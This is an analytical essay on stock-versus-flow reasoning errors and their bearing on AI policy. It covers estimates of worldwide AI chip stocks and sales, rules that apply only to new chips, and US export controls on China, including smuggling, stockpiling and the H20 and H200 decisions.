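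Sterman and Booth Sweeney connect this mistake to support for "wait and see" policies, under which governments would hold off on large cuts until the harm is clearer. Someone who thinks the atmosphere responds as soon as emissions stop growing will underestimate the delay and see little risk in waiting, because they expect that a later government could fix the problem quickly.

That explanation is plausible, but the share of wrong answers is not enough to establish it. People also favour waiting because they doubt the forecasts, care more about present costs or expect cheaper technology. To show that the misunderstanding affects policy views, researchers would need to find that people who make the mistake are more likely to favour waiting, and preferably that correcting it changes their minds. Sterner and colleagues note that earlier work on the carbon dioxide task had not tested whether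 performance was related to support for climate policy.

Sterner and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 214 people taking an online course on sustainability. Participants did much better when asked directly how emissions and absorption must compare for the amount to stabilize. The researchers conclude that people know the rule and how to use it, but often do not recognize when it applies.

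### Exponential growth bias

People also underestimate compounding, an error called exponential growth bias, which is separate from stock-flow failure. When a stock grows exponentially, the correlation heuristic gives the right shape, but someone who uses it could still badly underestimate how large the stock will become.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked Swiss university students how many cases of a disease a country would have after 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low. Adding 26% of the original 974 each day, without compounding, would give about 8,600, so the median answer was much closer to the result of straight-line growth than to the correct one.

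The wording made a large difference here too. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median answer rose to 256,000. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was exactly right.

For this bias, unlike the carbon dioxide mistake, there is experimental evidence of an effect on policy views. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told Americans in March 2020 how many coronavirus infections the country had and that the number was doubling every three days. Participants then estimated the number of infections after 15 days, some in one step and others in five three-day steps. The five-step group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members more strongly supported social distancing and a lockdown. Both groups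 had the same facts, so the difference in support probably came from how they worked out the consequences. If the steps had no effect, a difference in support that large would arise by chance about one time in 40, so the evidence is decent but not overwhelming.

Commentators already apply the idea to AI. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, for example, argues that people neglect exponential trends, and correctly notes that something that doubles twice a year grows a millionfold in a decade. But the students in the Swiss experiment knew both the growth rate and that it would continue for 30 days. Someone who expects slower AI progress may understand compounding and doubt that the doubling will last.

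### From the experiments to AI policy

To get from these findings to a claim about AI policy, one could argue as follows:

1. Educated people fail simple tasks about accumulation and delay.
2. Expertise does little to prevent this.
3. AI policy problems have the same structure as the tasks.
4. Therefore, people who make AI policy make the same errors.

The experiments are good evidence that people make stock and flow errors, at least when they work alone and without a hint about which rule to use. But the error rates can't be carried over to AI. The medical students tested by Brunstein and colleagues did far better with some stories than with others, and nobody knows how people would do with a story about AI chips.

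The claim about expertise has weaker support. Medical training did not reliably help, but a course on stocks and flows did. It is less clear whether such a course also helps people manage a changing system. Sterman describes a small 2008 comparison by Jensen in which 47 Scandinavian students had to keep simulated populations of rabbits and foxes in balance. Students of system dynamics succeeded about as often as engineering students and first-year students, but the groups differed in too many other ways to show whether the training helped. The beer game included executives, but Sterman pools their results with everyone else's, and even an experienced executive may never have run a brewery's supply chain. None of these studies tested people with long experience on the kind of problem they deal with at work.

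AI policy resembles the tasks more closely on some questions than on others. Chips, trained models and copies of weights accumulate, and many of them arrive after long delays. But participants in the department store task know both flows exactly, while someone estimating another country's computing power has to guess how many chips it buys and retires, so a wrong forecast may come from poor data rather than faulty reasoning.

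The beer game is also a better model of companies than of governments. Its players order every week and react to what they have in stock, whereas a government may not revisit a rule for a year. Sterman thinks companies get into trouble because each knows its own orders but not its competitors', and he doubts that managers simply forget what they have ordered. His examples of unstable markets where nobody sees the whole supply line include electronic components, machine tools and commercial construction, all of which matter for AI data centers. He adds that researchers still need to test this explanation in real firms. If it is right, AI companies could together order too many chips even though each keeps perfect track of its own orders.

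Even if AI policy had the same structure as the experimental tasks, it would not follow that policy makers would make the same errors, because they have analysts, spreadsheets and time that the participants did not. A spreadsheet that adds inflows and subtracts outflows would prevent the mistake people make in the department store task.

Working in groups may help too. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, gave a multiple-choice version of the carbon dioxide task to 141 students and staff at an Australian university. Participants answered alone, and most then discussed the problem with one or three others in a ten-minute online chat. Success rates rose markedly after discussion, because group members exposed the flaws in each other's reasoning. In earlier studies, which tested people individually, only 6% to 44% answered correctly. Xie and colleagues consider some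 of the participants in those studies a good proxy for policy makers.

This reassurance has limits. Discussion may help less with AI questions on which experts disagree, because the carbon dioxide task has one correct answer, and a person who has found it can prove it to the others. Sterman notes that consultants and models share many of the limitations of the managers they advise. And if Sterner and colleagues are right that people mainly fail to notice when the rule applies, a policy maker with excellent analysts may never ask them for the calculation. For example, an analyst could correctly estimate how much a regulation will reduce chip sales without anyone asking what will happen to the stock of chips.

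A bad policy also does not prove that its makers reasoned badly, because the same policy can result from different beliefs or goals. A government that restricts chip sales to a rival may know that the rival's stock will keep growing and only want to slow that growth. It may also want to please voters or protect its own industry. A government that waits before investing in safety research may have misjudged how long the research takes, or may care more about other spending.

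What people say about the stock is better evidence. Someone who reasons correctly could say "we should halve chip exports", but "we halved chip exports last year, so their stock of chips must be shrinking" is a stock-flow error unless the speaker has reason to think more chips are being retired than bought. Officials' forecasts can also be informative. The conference abstract *Learning How Accumulation Works* gives the example of authorities who underestimated how long Beijing's pollution would take to clear before the 2008 Olympics. They misjudged how fast a stock would drain, though a single wrong forecast could also come from bad data or a wish to sound optimistic.

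No published experiment appears to have tested for these errors with questions about AI, or with people who work on AI policy, so the claim that AI policy makers are prone to them is an extrapolation. The experiments justify checking a particular argument or forecast for these errors, but not assuming that it contains them.

Researchers could test policy makers directly. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports interviews with 217 policy makers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. More than half were climate negotiators, and eight were heads of delegations. The study examined how people respond to forecasts, but in a similar one, researchers could show AI officials a graph of chips bought and retired each year and ask when the stock will peak. They could also ask which policy the officials prefer before and after seeing the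 answer.

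## Total computing power and newly added computing power

Estimates of the world's AI computing power (a stock) come from adding up the chips companies sell each quarter (a flow). This makes it easy to describe the flow as if it were the stock, and the best-known public estimate contained this error in early 2026. The error did little harm because sales and the total were growing at similar rates, but it would matter a great deal if sales stopped growing.

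### Chips sold and chips in operation

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of those chips were running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install hardware after delivery, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the chips reach a data center, for instance when it sells them to a server maker. If chips start running one quarter after their sale, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

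The gap is this large because sales grow so fast. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last three months of sales make up about a fifth of everything ever sold, and the last six months more than a third. If sales were constant and chips lasted four years, a three-month delay would keep only about 6% of the total out of use.

All these numbers are rough because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI infers sales from revenue and prices, and in most of its 90% confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

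By the same estimates, total computing power tripled during 2025, and companies added 2.7 times as much that year as in 2024. Those two ratios are enough to work out the figures for earlier years, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Added during the year | Total sold by the end of the year | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 1.7 | |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3-fold |

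In 2025, total computing power grew at a faster rate than the annual additions to it. This is normal after a surge in sales, when the total is still small compared with what companies add each year. The total's growth rate then gradually falls toward the growth rate of sales.

In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total computing power to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025. If it grows 2.5-fold to threefold, companies will have sold 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

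### A trend in sales described as a trend in the total

Early in 2026, Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But according to its description of the method, the researchers had fitted a trend line to the computing power sold in each quarter, so 3.3 was the growth rate of newly added computing power rather than the total.

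In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You used the more accurate word "new" in the title of *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. They found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

The headline figures of 3.3-fold and 2.5-fold both describe growth in sales, though a reader might take them to mean that growth in the total had slowed. They differ mainly because they cover different years. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the newer trend leaves that year out. The data behind the older estimate already showed the slower pace, with sales rising from 0.92 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6-fold a year.

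Sales may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

The older headline was also close to correct for the total. In the table above, the total grew by an average of 3.4 times a year over 2024 and 2025.

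### Why sales and the total grow together

Suppose companies sell computing power at a yearly rate F, which grows continuously at rate g, and that a fraction d of the total S retires each year. The accumulation rule then says

rate of change of S = F − d × S

If S also grows at rate g, its rate of change is g × S. Setting the two expressions equal gives

S = F ÷ (g + d)

As long as g and d stay constant, the total is therefore a fixed multiple of sales, so both grow at the same rate. When g = 0, the formula reduces to the equilibrium level from the first section, which is inflow divided by retirement rate.

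Growth of 2.5 times a year means g = ln 2.5 = 0.92. If d is 0.25, meaning an average chip life of four years, then S = F ÷ 1.17. The world's total computing power then equals only about ten months of sales at the current rate.

If the total starts above or below the value given by this formula, the relative gap soon becomes small, because new chips come to provide far more computing power than the old ones. With these values, the gap shrinks by 69% each year.

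This is the case of exponential growth, in which the correlation heuristic gives the right answer.

### When sales stop growing

The growth rate could change soon. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, but saw no guarantee that rapid growth would continue afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 finding that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

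Suppose sales stop growing but do not fall. The correlation heuristic predicts that the total will level off too. But sales are running at 1.17 times the total per year, and only a quarter of the total retires per year. With constant sales, the total after t years is

S(t) = F/d + (S(0) − F/d) × e^(−dt)

Here F/d is 4.67 times the starting total, so after one year S is 4.67 − 3.67 × 0.78 = 1.81 times its starting value. The world's computing power therefore rises by 81% in the year that sales stop growing.

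The table shows the total under this and other assumptions, as a multiple of the total at the start.

| What happens to sales of computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| They grow 49% a year | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| They stay constant | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| They halve, then stay constant | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
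| They fall by 79%, then stay constant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| They stop | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Sales would have to fall by 79% to match retirements and hold total computing power constant. If sales halved, which the industry would surely regard as a collapse, the total would still grow by more than 50% in two years.

The row with 49% growth represents constant spending. Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. If buyers spend the same amount every year and chips keep improving at that pace, total computing power still doubles in the first year. So a report that AI spending has "flattened" describes the flow of money that buys new computing power, which then adds to the stock. Epoch AI also notes that constant spending could increase the stock for years.

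Sales of one generation of chips, Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, have already followed a similar pattern. They peaked in the third quarter of 2024, then fell sharply as buyers moved to newer designs. These figures are Epoch AI's estimates, with a running total added.

| Quarter | H100s and H200s sold | All sold so far |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 791,000 | 2.9 million |
| Q4 2024 | 681,000 | 3.6 million |
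| Q1 2025 | 329,000 | 3.9 million |
| Q2 2025 | 228,000 | 4.2 million |
| Q3 2025 | 127,000 | 4.3 million |

Quarterly sales fell by 84% in a year, while the total number sold to date rose by almost half. That total can never fall, because it still counts chips that are no longer in use. But even if a quarter of these chips had gone out of use each year, the number in use would have kept rising until about the middle of 2025, nine months after quarterly sales peaked.

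A company's computing power can also grow when the world's does not, because it can take over chips that others were using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which added nothing to the world total. But if two companies that together used 20% of the world total grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the total.

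### How long chips last

The 25% retirement rate is an assumption. Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts three to six years, which corresponds to retirement rates of 33% to 17%. Using a different rate within that range makes little difference to the results.

| Chip life | Growth of the total in a year of constant sales | Fall in sales needed to hold the total level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years on average | 78% | 73% |
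| 4 years on average | 81% | 79% |
| 6 years on average | 84% | 85% |
| Exactly 4 years for every chip | 90% | 97% at first |

The last row keeps the average chip lifetime the same but changes when chips retire. Under a constant retirement rate, some chips leave use soon after they arrive. If every chip instead runs for exactly four years, the only chips retiring now are those sold four years ago, when sales were about a fortieth of today's level. So few chips retire that sales would have to fall almost to zero before the total stopped growing. Retirements increase later, as the much larger batches from recent years reach four years old.

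Real chips probably fall between the two patterns. Some fail early, and many of the rest stay in service until a contract ends or running them is no longer worth the electricity bill. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the constant retirement rate is wrong, it probably retires too many young chips, and the total would keep growing a little longer than in the main example.

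### Rules that cover only new chips

In the examples so far, people underestimate how much existing chips matter, but they can also overestimate it when a rule applies only to new chips.

Suppose a law requires every new AI chip to have a built-in location check, which lets a regulator confirm what country the chip is in. Millions of chips without the check are already running and will last for years, so the law may seem likely to achieve little until they wear out.

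But the old chips shrink as a share of the total for two reasons, since some of them retire and the total grows around them. After t years, the share of computing power that the law does not cover is

uncovered share = e^(−(g + d) × t)

With g = 0.92 and d = 0.25, old chips would make up 31% of installed compute after one year and 10% after two. The law would therefore cover 69% and then 90%, even though 78% of the old chips would still be running after the first year. Coverage would rise this fast mostly because installed compute grows. If owners kept every old chip running, perhaps because chips without the check had become more valuable, coverage would still reach 63% after one year and 85% after two.

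The 2025 figures provide a check that requires no assumption about retirement. The total tripled that year, so two-thirds of all the computing power sold by December was less than a year old. A leading developer would have been covered even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later, so at least three-quarters of its computing power was new.

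Coverage would be slower if sales stopped growing, as the table shows for a retirement rate of 25%.

| Sales after the law takes effect | Covered after 1 year | Covered after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| They keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 69% | 90% |
| They stay constant | 57% | 75% |
| They halve, then stay constant | 40% | 60% |
| They only replace retired chips | 22% | 39% |

The last row is the familiar case and probably the source of the intuition. When a fleet is no longer growing, like the cars in a rich country, a rule for new cars spreads only as fast as old ones are retired. The same would be true of an AI company that had stopped expanding, or of a country that could buy few new chips, so we can learn little about China from a worldwide average.

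These examples count time from when the first covered chips begin operating. A law that applied to chips sold after a certain date would take longer to reach the same coverage, because buyers would still be installing chips they had bought before that date. If chips began operating one quarter after they were sold, the law would cover 58% of installed compute after a year and 69% after 15 months.

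Whether 69% is enough depends on the purpose of the law. If regulators want to know where most of the world's computing power is, or to monitor the companies with the newest and largest data centers, new chips are what matter and the rule works quickly. If they want to stop anyone from secretly assembling a particular number of chips, what matters is how much computing power remains uncovered. Of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, about 12.5 million would still be running without the check a year later, roughly 40 times the computing power of Colossus 1. The worry about old chips is justified for this purpose, although someone would still have to buy or rent them from their current owners.

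### Chips and data centers on the way

Players in the beer game tended to forget beer they had ordered but not yet received. The same mistake with AI chips would be to assume that if sales stop, owners will have only the chips they are now running.

By the same estimates, if all sales had stopped at the end of 2025 and chips took three months to install, operating compute would still have grown by 25% over the next three months, from 16 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, minus a few retired chips. If installation took six months, operating compute would have grown by two-thirds over the next six months, from 12 million to 20 million.

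Data centers have a longer supply line than chips, usually taking one to two years to build. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, showed 76 large AI sites in operation and 20 under construction in November 2026. The number of sites under construction probably understates the computing power to come, because new sites tend to be bigger. Epoch AI reported in June that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

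News about this supply line can itself confuse a stock with a flow. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) passes on two figures, which cover data centers of all kinds:

- The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 25 gigawatts of new projects entering the US pipeline in the last quarter of 2025, about half of the 49 gigawatts in the quarter before.
- The real estate firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in North America's main markets was 6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, down from 6.4 a year earlier.

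The drop from 49 to 25 gigawatts is in an inflow. The pipeline still grew that quarter unless developers completed or cancelled more than 25 gigawatts of projects, and completions alone almost certainly fell well short of that. CBRE's figure is a stock, so its fall means that developers in those markets finished or abandoned slightly more than they started over the year. That is better evidence of a slowdown in building than the drop in inflow.

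Developers announced 74 gigawatts of projects in six months, but they were building only 6 gigawatts in the main markets. Much of the rest may be under construction elsewhere or waiting for power and permits, and some will never be built. Announced projects are therefore a poor guide to how much computing power would still arrive after a halt, much worse than chips that buyers have already paid for.

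Long delays may slow growth as well as postpone it. Epoch AI argues that investors will not commit to a thousandfold expansion at once, but will expand in steps and look at the returns before each new one. If each step is tenfold and takes two years from plan to results, investment can grow by at most a factor of 3.2 a year. If each step takes three years, the limit is a factor of 2.2. In practice, companies often order the next data center before the last one has earned anything, so the actual limit is looser. But with longer delays, they must still either wait longer for evidence or risk more money without it.

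### More work from the same chips

Computing power is also only a proxy for the work that chips can do, and the result depends on the unit of measurement. Venkat Somala and Josh You give an example from 2026 in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. In one quarter, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. A regulator who only counted chips would have missed much of the increase.

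H100-equivalents correct for this, but they are based on a chip's peak operations per second. Running a model for users also depends on memory and on how quickly chips can pass data to one another. Jason Li accounts for both in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Both measures describe hardware, but better software and more efficient models let the same hardware do more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of that, since the computing power a dollar buys grows by about half each year. Even at the low end of the range, a sixfold annual improvement remains to be explained. Some of this may come from lower profit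 margins, but much of it presumably comes from smaller models and better software.

If all of it did, a world that bought no new chips would lose 22% of its computing power in a year but could still do nearly five times as much work at a given level of performance. So even if a rule holds installed compute constant, what people can do with it can still grow.

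## Export controls: limiting new chips when old ones remain

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. These export controls limit one inflow of chips, but Chinese companies keep the chips they already own and can also buy domestic chips, smuggle in banned ones or rent chips in other countries. Last year's imports alone therefore cannot show whether the controls are working.

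### China's computing power by source

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts chips by how Chinese companies got them. The table shows its results alongside a second smuggling estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). All figures are in H100-equivalents and run to about the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
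| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggling, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Chinese companies therefore owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is right, or about 2 million if Epoch AI's is. Both totals include any chips that have since burned out.

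The legal figure is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, though sales before the first controls are uncertain. The legal figure also excludes orders that were still waiting for approval. The domestic figure excludes the smallest chipmakers, and its count for several others stops in mid-2025. It also assumes that Chinese chips always reach their rated speed, which ChinaTalk doubts. Huawei's chips account for more than three-quarters of the domestic figure.

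Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases account for almost 90% of that, one concerning employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Some of these chips may never have reached China, but other smuggling surely went unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000. A separate calculation, which multiplied the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each one sells, gave 700,000.

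The dealer calculation and ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate both borrow from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Neither covers chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

Smuggling also responds to the controls. The *Financial Times* reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the computing power that legal H20 sales had been adding each quarter. Smugglers would have brought in some of those chips anyway, but the total inflow clearly falls by less than legal imports do.

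Rented chips add to the computing power a company can use but not to the stock it owns, and the company loses them when the contract ends. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is its least certain figure. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips can serve large training runs, because of the distance to China, but distance shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since a developer can run the whole job inside the foreign data center and bring home only the finished model.

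### A strong Chinese model soon after the controls

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. Some people concluded that export controls had failed.

DeepSeek had trained these models largely on Nvidia chips that it could buy legally, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The October 2022 rule banned chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of them before a new rule banned the H800 in October 2023.

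The second rule, in October 2023, stopped the inflow of H800s but did not reduce the stock already in China. The V3 training run needed roughly the computation that one or two thousand H100s can do in two months, and that number of chips is a percent or two of the H800s China already had. Even a perfectly enforced ban from that date could not have prevented the run.

DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but poor evidence about the 2023 rule. Someone who thinks the controls failed could reply that this distinction hardly matters. If the aim was to keep China from building strong models, the United States missed it, and the reason matters mainly to whoever writes the next rule. They could add that DeepSeek needed far less computing power than many had expected. More efficient methods and training on a stronger model's outputs both let developers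 do more with the same stock of chips.

On the other side, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money had never been an obstacle for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A company that wants more chips has reason to complain, but there are other signs of a shortage. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek's models still produce most of their text on Western hardware. Judging the controls requires knowing how much further ahead Chinese developers would have been without them, and this evidence doesn't show that.

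The 2023 rule will be easier to judge fairly as the H800s age. The H100, on which the H800 is based, first shipped in 2022, and leading chips have typically stopped being used for frontier training about four years after release. So from around 2026, a strong Chinese model is less likely to have been trained on the old stock. But smuggled newer chips have been replenishing that stock, so analysts would still have to find out which chips were used to train the model.

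### A falling share of the world total

The opposite conclusion, that the controls are working, often rests on China's share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts that share at just over 5% at the end of 2025 and finds that it has fallen over time.

A country's share of world computing power falls whenever its own stock grows more slowly than the world total. The world total tripled in 2025. A country that doubled its computing power that year would have lost a third of its share, and China's computing power would have shrunk only if its share had fallen by more than two-thirds.

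The share also depends on what counts as Chinese. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

| What counts as China's | Approximate share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei | 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (Epoch AI's median) | 8–9% |
| All of ChinaTalk's sources, including rented chips | 14% |

Leaving out smuggled chips affects the trend as well as the level. Epoch AI's median estimates put them at about 2.4% of the world total at the end of 2024 and 3.3% a year later. By these medians, smuggling offset part of the fall in the legal share, but the ranges are so wide that even the direction of change is uncertain.

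A falling share also doesn't show that the controls caused the fall. American companies were spending so much on data centers that China's share might have dropped anyway. Prices are better evidence that supply is tight. In AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a source says that a server with eight H200s, Nvidia chips similar in speed to the H100, cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by the end of October 2026. That was about three times its price a year earlier. But Beijing was also restricting imports by then, so U.S. controls were not the only cause of the shortage.

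Whether the share or the absolute level matters depends on what the controls are for. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they are about advanced AI rather than chips as such. It says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and that a comparable effort in 2030 could take millions. If the number of chips needed to compete keeps rising like that, a country whose stock grows more slowly falls behind, and the share is a sensible measure.

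China's ability to do a fixed task, such as running a model that can help with cyberattacks, depends on how much computing power it has, not on its share of the total. The task does not need more computing power when American companies buy more chips, and better software usually reduces the amount needed. China's two million H100-equivalents could support at least 80 projects of GPT-4's size at once, so its 5% share should give little comfort to an official worried about such uses.

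### Huawei's shipments and its stockpiles

Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, with a total computing power of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Part of this output comes from using up a stock of foreign components, so these figures don't measure Huawei's production capacity.

An AI chip combines memory with one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. The best chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. The table shows where Epoch AI expects the memory for the 2026 chips to come from. The last column is calculated from the chips' ratings.

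| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 385,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 125,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of the computing power Huawei adds in 2026 therefore depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Many of its logic dies have a similar origin. IFP reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Each 910C needs two dies, so that would be enough for about a million chips. ChinaTalk's count of 910Cs up to the end of 2025 and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 add up to almost exactly that number.

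Epoch AI's model projects that the stockpile will run out in 2026. If it does, if smuggling stops, and if production with Chinese memory grows by half in 2027, Huawei's total output would still fall from 880,000 to about 765,000 H100-equivalents. Anyone who treated shipments as a measure of capacity would overestimate the capacity of Huawei's factories in 2026, then think the factories were in trouble in 2027 while they were expanding.

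Shipments are still the right figure for estimating China's computing power, because a chip built from stockpiled parts runs as well as any other. Two-thirds of the 2026 chips don't need foreign memory, and Chinese memory production is growing quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Current shipments could easily understate what Huawei can make by the end of the decade.

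Making chips uses up stockpiled memory but not stockpiled equipment. SMIC, which makes Huawei's newer dies, relies on an older generation of lithography machines and can keep up its current output after a ban as long as it can maintain them. A machine bought shortly before a ban is therefore worth much more to the buyer than memory bought for the same price.

### Buying ahead of a ban

According to IFP, plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked nearly six months before the United States enacted them in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

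Suppose a factory uses 10,000 units of memory a month and learns that a ban will begin in six months. If it triples its purchases to 30,000 a month, it buys 180,000 units before the ban, uses 60,000 of them and has 120,000 left. Those last another year, so the ban doesn't affect production until 18 months after the factory learned of it. Until then, the factory's only added cost is from buying early.

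Import statistics would be misleading throughout this period because production would not have changed. Imports would boom before the ban, which might look like a reason to hurry, and then collapse, which might look like success.

Stockpiling has limits. Suppliers may be unable to triple their deliveries, storage ties up money, and stockpiled parts become outdated. Most of Huawei's stockpiled memory was an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT, so Huawei could only use it to make more of the previous chip.

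Governments can give buyers less time to stockpile by shortening the warning before a control takes effect. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 exports by telling Nvidia directly that it needed a licence. A November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day it was published, three days after officials filed it for public inspection. But companies need time to work out how to comply with a complicated rule, and surprise rules tend to contain mistakes that a consultation would have caught. Secrecy also doesn't help much once buyers expect further restrictions, because they will stockpile even if nothing leaks.

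### The H20 and H200 decisions

The importance of a chip sale depends on how much computing power the buyer already has. The table compares four quantities of chips with the two million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents and an H200 as about one.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Compared with China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
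| H20s on order in April 2025 | 1.3 million | 195,000 | 10% |
| H200s that Beijing might admit | under 200,000 | under 200,000 | under 10% |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 30% |
| H200s in a proposed sale of three million | 3 million | 3 million | 150% |

IFP argued in 2025 that the $16 billion H20 order would more than double the number of H20s in China. That was a fair comparison given its figure of about a million H20s already there. The order looks much smaller relative to all of China's computing power. But the H20 is designed for running models rather than training them, and IFP estimates that it is 20% better than the H100 at running them. By this measure, 1.3 million H20s equal about 1.6 million H100s. Whether the sale was a modest addition or an enormous one therefore depends on whether the buyers wanted the chips for training models or running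 them.

The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports. The H200 has followed a similar course. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The agency then approved sales to ten companies.

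This time the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should run their models on Chinese chips where possible. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

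Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington counts these chips as having arrived. Beijing does not, because it has yet to let them into the mainland, so they are still in the supply line. Only Beijing's approval is needed to let them in, and they would add more to China's stock than all its legal chip imports up to 2025.

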